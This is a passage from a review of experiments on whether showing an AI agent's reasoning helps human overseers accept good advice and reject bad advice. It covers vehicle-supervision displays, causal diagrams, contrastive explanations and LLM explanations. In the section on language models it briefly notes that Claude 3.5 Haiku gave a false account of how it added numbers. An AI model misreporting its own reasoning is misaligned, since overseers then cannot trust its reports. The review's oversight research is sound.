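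Kulveit thinks society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. But when a judgement can't be written out, Kulveit would prefer people to describe where it came from and how well similar judgements have done. Dr. Di could say that her bad feeling about the worksheet is based on 15 years of teaching, and that such feelings have been right more often than not. A shared model could store these feelings as a source of evidence with a known record, leaving the reasons behind them unspecified.

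The argument relies on analogy and personal experience. A good record can also mislead, as the pneumonia networks' accuracy did. Kulveit's advice to ask what a judgement was trained on would have been more useful in that case, because the answer would have led doctors to consider the care those patients had received.

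## Whether people decide better when they see an agent's reasoning

The evidence behind Jain's proposal comes from experiments on people who make decisions with an AI system's help. Some of these experiments varied how much of the system's reasoning people could see. Seeing the reasoning usually makes people better at accepting good advice, but it helps them reject bad advice much less reliably, and rejecting bad advice is an overseer's main job.

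### Displays for operators of unmanned vehicles

The most favourable evidence comes from military research on people who supervise several unmanned vehicles at once. Many of these studies use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, traces it to a theory of how people such as pilots keep track of events. A pilot has to notice the aircraft nearby, understand what they are doing together, and predict what they will do next. SAT applies the same three steps to an agent:

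- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers why, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

For the rescue robot, a Level 1 display would show the 10-step route. Level 2 would add the rubble and the locked door, and Level 3 would add the expected arrival time and the chance that the battery will run out first. An agent with a causal graph could use it to fill in Levels 2 and 3, though the model doesn't require one.

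Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested such displays on people directing air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a Plan A and a backup Plan B, and the participant chose between them. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was wrong in three of the eight. The simplest display gave only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The third also stated what the agent was unsure about, for example how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara's account of the results implies roughly these rates:

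| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Participants made the right decision on an estimated 68% of missions with the simplest display and 86% with the fullest. Always following the agent would have been right 62.5% of the time. With the fullest display, participants took no longer to decide, reported no more workload, and trusted the agent's recommendations more.

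Two features of the experiment made this result easier to achieve. The agent was wrong because it lacked information that participants had received in separate messages, such as the commander's intentions. The reasons on the display were always accurate. Participants therefore had to notice what the agent didn't know, which is easier than finding a false belief in its reasoning.

Bhaskara reviewed five early studies, including Mercado's. The others gave less support for adding further detail. In one, an agent suggested route changes to people guiding a convoy. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but most of this improvement disappeared when the display also showed how old the fog report was. In another study, people planning a route used more fuel when they saw both reasons and predictions than when they saw only reasons.

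Selkowitz and colleagues asked people to monitor a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and likely future best when the display included predicted outcomes, but this advantage was no longer clear when the display also showed uncertainty. Across the five studies, transparency didn't change workload, slowed decisions in only one experiment, and had inconsistent effects on trust.

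Later reviews have reported that transparency can improve how people use automated advice without slowing them down. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This doesn't rule out an effect. The displays in this field range from a coloured route to a page of reasons and forecasts, so an average across them may not mean much.

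### Following good advice and missing bad advice

A series of Australian experiments separates the two parts of using advice well. Participants choose which of two vehicles to send on a mission, considering travel time, fuel and how easy each vehicle is to spot. Each factor's importance varies by mission, and conditions on the map, such as rain, can change a vehicle's scores. A program called the Recommender does the same calculation and suggests a vehicle.

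*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one of these experiments, in which 131 students completed 200 missions each. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of them. The simpler display showed only how the Recommender had weighed the three factors. The fuller display also had bar graphs of its calculated scores, with a symbol above each bar for every condition it had taken into account. If the Recommender had failed to account for rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. Participants could therefore find the mistake by comparing the two, and they had up to 25 seconds to do so.

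With the fuller display, participants accepted correct advice more often, by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations, but did not reject wrong advice more often. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. Overall, they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but they were also more inclined to agree with the advice, whether or not it was correct.

Some participants also saw how confident the Recommender was. "Highly confident" meant that it was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. These participants rejected more advice when confidence was lower, but they rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Mercado's display had instead shown specifically what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog, which may have been more useful because people knew what to check.

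*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments that used this task. On average, people with fuller displays accepted more of the correct advice and were better at telling right advice from wrong, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. They were also more likely to agree with the advice. In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people rejected fewer of the wrong recommendations when the display was more transparent.

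Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that people would study the reasons more carefully if they could choose when to see them. They tested this with two groups of students, of 73 and 88, using a Recommender that was wrong 20% of the time. Participants opened the fuller display on only 39% and 43% of missions, although there was no penalty for opening it, and 33 of the 161 never did. In the first group, people opened it more often for missions they considered difficult, but not significantly more often for missions where a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate when they had the choice than with either fixed display.

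Part of the problem may be that difficult missions aren't necessarily the ones where the program makes mistakes. The Recommender could fail to account for rain on a mission that seemed easy, and a participant who opened the fuller display only for difficult missions would miss the error. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, also let people request information about an agent's reasoning when they wanted it. This reduced workload and increased trust compared with having to go through all the information in a fixed order, but performance stayed the same.

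In an experiment by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, reported in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, the extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although people seemed to examine it more closely without one. The researchers had expected it to help most when people received no recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. The information may have mainly reassured people about the recommendation they had been given. That would be useful when the recommendation was right, and it would explain why the same displays did so little to expose wrong ones.

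*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that transparency made people's use of advice more accurate, but feedback on how well they were calibrating their trust did not.

### More accurate than before, but less accurate than the AI

Researchers call it overreliance when people accept wrong advice, and complementarity when a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. A display can improve people's average accuracy without producing complementarity, and it can increase overreliance at the same time.

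Suppose an AI system recommends one of two treatments for each of 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. Doctors make the final decision. These figures are invented:

| | Correct advice followed (of 900) | Wrong advice rejected (of 100) | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the display | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Doctors with the display | 828 | 40 | 868 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |

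The display raises the doctors' accuracy from 77% to 86.8%, but they catch 10 fewer of the AI's mistakes, and the hospital would get more decisions right by using the AI alone. A study that compared only the first two rows would still report a large success.

Write p for the AI's accuracy, h for the share of correct advice that people follow and r for the share of wrong advice that they reject. With two options, the pair beats the AI alone if

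(1 − p) × r > p × (1 − h)

People improve on an AI's decisions only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. When the AI is right 90% of the time, even doctors who caught every error would do worse than the AI if they overturned more than 11% of its correct advice. Mercado's participants were in a much better position because their agent was right only 62.5% of the time, which left many mistakes to correct and relatively few correct plans to spoil.

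*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the largest review of experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them brought gains when people were more accurate than the AI and losses when the AI was more accurate. Tasks that involved choosing between options also tended to show losses, while results were significantly better for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

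Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the AI explaining itself, and found no significant effect. Their average covers many kinds of explanation, most of which only marked the words or features that had influenced a prediction, so it is weak evidence about causal models. But anyone who expects causal explanations to produce complementarity has to show why they would work when explanations in general have not.

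*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) suggests why explanations may have made so little difference. Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people help from an AI system about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school entrance test questions. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve their results further, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

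### Causal diagrams on familiar subjects

The explanations in most of these studies were not causal models. Experiments by the computer scientist Samantha Kleinberg and colleagues are more relevant because participants saw causal diagrams before choosing what to do, although no AI system was involved. The diagrams concerned everyday matters such as health, and the researchers compared people who saw them with people who received no extra information.

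Earlier research had found that people are good at learning small causal structures and using them to make decisions. But *Less is more* points out that this research tested people on topics they knew nothing about. In one example, participants learned which fertilizer makes plants bloom and then had to choose a fertilizer. It was unclear whether people could use a diagram just as well when it linked things they already had views about, such as exercise, stress and mental health.

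People often could not use causal information to make better decisions. *How causal information affects decisions* found, across several questions and subjects, that seeing a causal diagram could make choices less accurate in familiar domains. The same participants used diagrams successfully when the subject was completely new, so they knew how to read them. People with more experience of a subject did no better with the diagram, and sometimes did worse. It sometimes helped those with less experience, such as people without diabetes answering questions about managing it, though not in every domain.

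The researchers considered two explanations. Experienced people might ignore the diagram because they think they already know enough, or combining it with what they know might take too much mental effort. Ignoring it would explain why a diagram made no difference, but it less easily explains why a diagram made choices worse.

A later study, *Causal information changes how we reason*, examined how people arrived at their answers. In familiar domains, they considered their own experience, their beliefs and whether an action seemed feasible, as well as the information they were given. They were less likely to reason logically with a diagram than without any information, and they could make worse choices when they thought the diagram conflicted with their beliefs. The study also cites evidence that diagrams improved accuracy when they showed only the causal paths relevant to the decision, and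 that extra paths reduced accuracy.

Diagrams helped people least when they already knew the subject, which is awkward for epistemic transparency because overseers usually know their field. Suppose a nurse with 15 years' experience has to decide whether to call in extra staff, and an agent shows her a diagram of 20 causes of a busy ward. The diagram may leave out something she knows matters, such as staff catching flu themselves, and she would have to reconcile it with her own knowledge before deciding. A diagram with only the two or three relevant paths would probably serve her better, but whoever chose them might leave out the one the agent had got wrong.

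However, using a causal model to make a decision is different from checking the model for errors. The doctors who saw the asthma rule investigated it because it conflicted with what they knew. Someone choosing a treatment might have found the same conflict confusing. Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether people could choose well with a diagram they had reason to believe, not whether they could find an error in it. Their results are therefore a stronger reason for caution about putting a causal graph on a nurse's screen during a shift than about showing it to an expert who has time to review it.

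### Full answers, narrower answers and no answer

An agent can shorten an explanation by answering a narrower question, as the rescue robot could when its supervisor asked about a particular route. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested this idea on people, using agents whose programs consist of beliefs, goals and plans.

In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If a user asks why it fetched the card, the full answer has six parts. The agent wants coffee from the kitchen, it has its own card, a colleague's card is also available, another colleague with a coffee machine isn't in her office, it prefers using its own card to borrowing one, and it prefers kitchen coffee to buying some. If the user asks why it fetched its own card instead of the colleague's, the answer needs only two parts, that it has its own card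 and prefers to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical answer to this kind of contrastive question stayed about the same length once full answers had more than ten parts.

Both kinds of answer come from the program that the agent runs, so the explanations are more faithful than the StarCraft agent's. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 participants, each of whom received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read about three situations involving a robot making pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone, and then rated the systems.

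| Explanation | Median trust in the pancake robot (out of 5) | Median trust in the drone (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |

People who received full explanations gave median ratings of only about 3 to 3.2. Ratings for full and contrastive explanations differed significantly for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042), but neither differed significantly from ratings given without an explanation. In two of the six situations, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none.

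Participants preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two situations and the full ones in two others. Winikoff suspects that a contrastive answer disappoints people when it addresses an alternative they hadn't considered. One such answer explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may have been what participants wanted to know.

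The study measured only what people thought of the agents. Both agents behaved properly throughout, so higher trust was appropriate, but the study didn't test whether people would also trust a bad decision. A short, focused answer might raise trust just as much in an agent that was wrong. The lower ratings for full explanations are also hard to interpret. Winikoff suggests that the explanations were too long or complex, but in a study where an agent made mistakes, the same doubts might have led people to catch them.

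### Reading a language model's reasons

Language models add another difficulty because they can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. The researchers varied whether the model explained its answers. People relied more on answers with explanations, including wrong ones.

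People relied less on wrong answers when sources were added or when the explanation contradicted itself. They were therefore reading the text, and they became more careful when they noticed a mistake in it. This protects them from visible errors, but it would not have helped with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added numbers, which was false without containing a visible mistake.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, an earlier study by Si, Goyal and colleagues, found a similar result among 80 people checking whether claims were true. People who read a model's explanations worked faster than people who used a search engine and were about equally accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Seeing the model argue both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but people still did no better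 than with the search engine.

The explanations in these experiments were written for the reader. A chain of thought may be harder to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained small models on several kinds of reasoning text and asked 100 people how easy each kind was to interpret. The models performed best when trained on text from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, but people rated this text the least interpretable.

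An overseer may therefore have to choose between a rough text that is closer to the model's working and a polished summary that is easier to read. The summary may be riskier, because tidying the text could remove the hesitations and contradictions that made participants in Kim's experiment more cautious.

### When an answer is cheap to check

Supporters of explanations reply that most of the explanations behind these results didn't make the answer any easier to verify, as Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability*. An AI system that highlights the words "slow" and "cold" in a restaurant review shows the reader what influenced it, but the reader still has to judge the whole review. By contrast, someone given a solution to a maze can check whether the marked path crosses a wall, which is much easier than solving the maze.

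Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues used mazes to test the idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a 2023 paper with five studies and 731 participants. In their account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a problem against what they could gain, and accept the AI's answer if checking doesn't seem worthwhile. The experiments varied the difficulty of the maze, how hard the explanation was to follow, and the payment for a correct answer, and each affected overreliance. Explanations reduced it when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check.

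The choice can be written as a simple rule. Suppose that checking always reveals an error and lets the person correct it. Then checking is worthwhile if

effort of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a missed error

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a person loses 5 points for each error they miss. Checking an answer is then worth up to 0.5 points of effort to them. They will skip a check that takes 1 point's worth of effort, but will do it if an explanation reduces the effort to 0.3 points. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, checking is worth 0.1 points, and they will skip the check even with the explanation. People may therefore check less as agents become more reliable, and so miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

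This account explains several of the earlier results. Tatasciore's participants left the fuller display closed on most missions, even though opening it took one click, probably because they would then have had to read it. A few corrections to a map let the students supervising the rescue robot judge whether its route was the best one, which would have been much harder from the route alone. Sources may have helped Kim's participants by letting them check an answer without relying on the model's own argument.

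The Australian experiments are harder to explain in this way. The Recommender's display made its calculations fairly easy to check, and people decided faster with it, but they caught no more of its errors. They may have used the saved time to finish sooner instead of checking more thoroughly. A participant could also see from the graphs that Plan A had the shorter bars and agree, without comparing the symbols on the graphs with those on the map. Showing the missing rain symbol in red would have made the omission visible without that comparison, but only a second program that already had information about the omission could have drawn it.

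Causal claims are often the hardest to verify. Anyone can check a path through a maze by following it, and an engineer can test whether a hospital's backup works. But if an admissions agent claims that asthmatic patients would do well at home, a doctor can't confirm this just by reading an explanation. She can compare the claim with her own knowledge and ask where the figures came from, but settling the matter could require a trial. An explicit causal model is valuable because it makes such claims easy to find and question, even though they remain hard to verify.

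### Overseeing an agent and taking its advice

Most of these participants were taking an AI system's advice on a task of their own, such as answering a factual question or classifying a review. Success in such tasks is usually measured by how often the person's final answer is right. An overseer, however, is responsible for what the agent does. Because the agent will usually act unless the overseer intervenes, the errors that matter most are the ones the overseer fails to stop.

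The vehicle experiments come closest to oversight because participants had to approve or overrule a plan. Selkowitz's study also resembled oversight, since people had to understand what a robot was doing and what it would do next, although they didn't have to intervene. The StarCraft participants did one part of an overseer's work by predicting an agent's next move. In the pancake study people only rated an agent, and Kleinberg's experiments had no agent to oversee.

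The difference matters because a display that is good for advice can be bad for oversight. In the earlier case of the doctors and the AI system, suppose that following a wrong recommendation does 20 times as much harm as overturning a correct one.

| | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice overturned | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Doctors without the display | 50 | 180 | 1,180 |
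| Doctors with the display | 60 | 72 | 1,272 |

The AI alone made the most correct decisions, but it now does the most harm. The doctors without the display were right least often but do the least harm. With these figures, the display increases total harm whenever a missed error is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Reporting only average accuracy could therefore lead to the wrong design for a hospital or a weapons system. The Australian experiments are especially useful because they report the two kinds of error separately.

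Even in these experiments, participants probably performed better than they would in real oversight. The agents were wrong on 20% to 37.5% of missions. In 200 missions, a participant saw about 50 mistakes and learned after each mission whether the advice had been right. With an agent that was wrong 1% of the time, they would have seen two mistakes and had little reason to keep checking its advice. On the other hand, most participants in the Australian experiments were students with less than an hour of training. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency improves performance.

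The participants also could not correct the agent's model. Someone who noticed that the Recommender had ignored the rain could choose the other vehicle for that mission, but could not stop the Recommender from ignoring rain on the next one.
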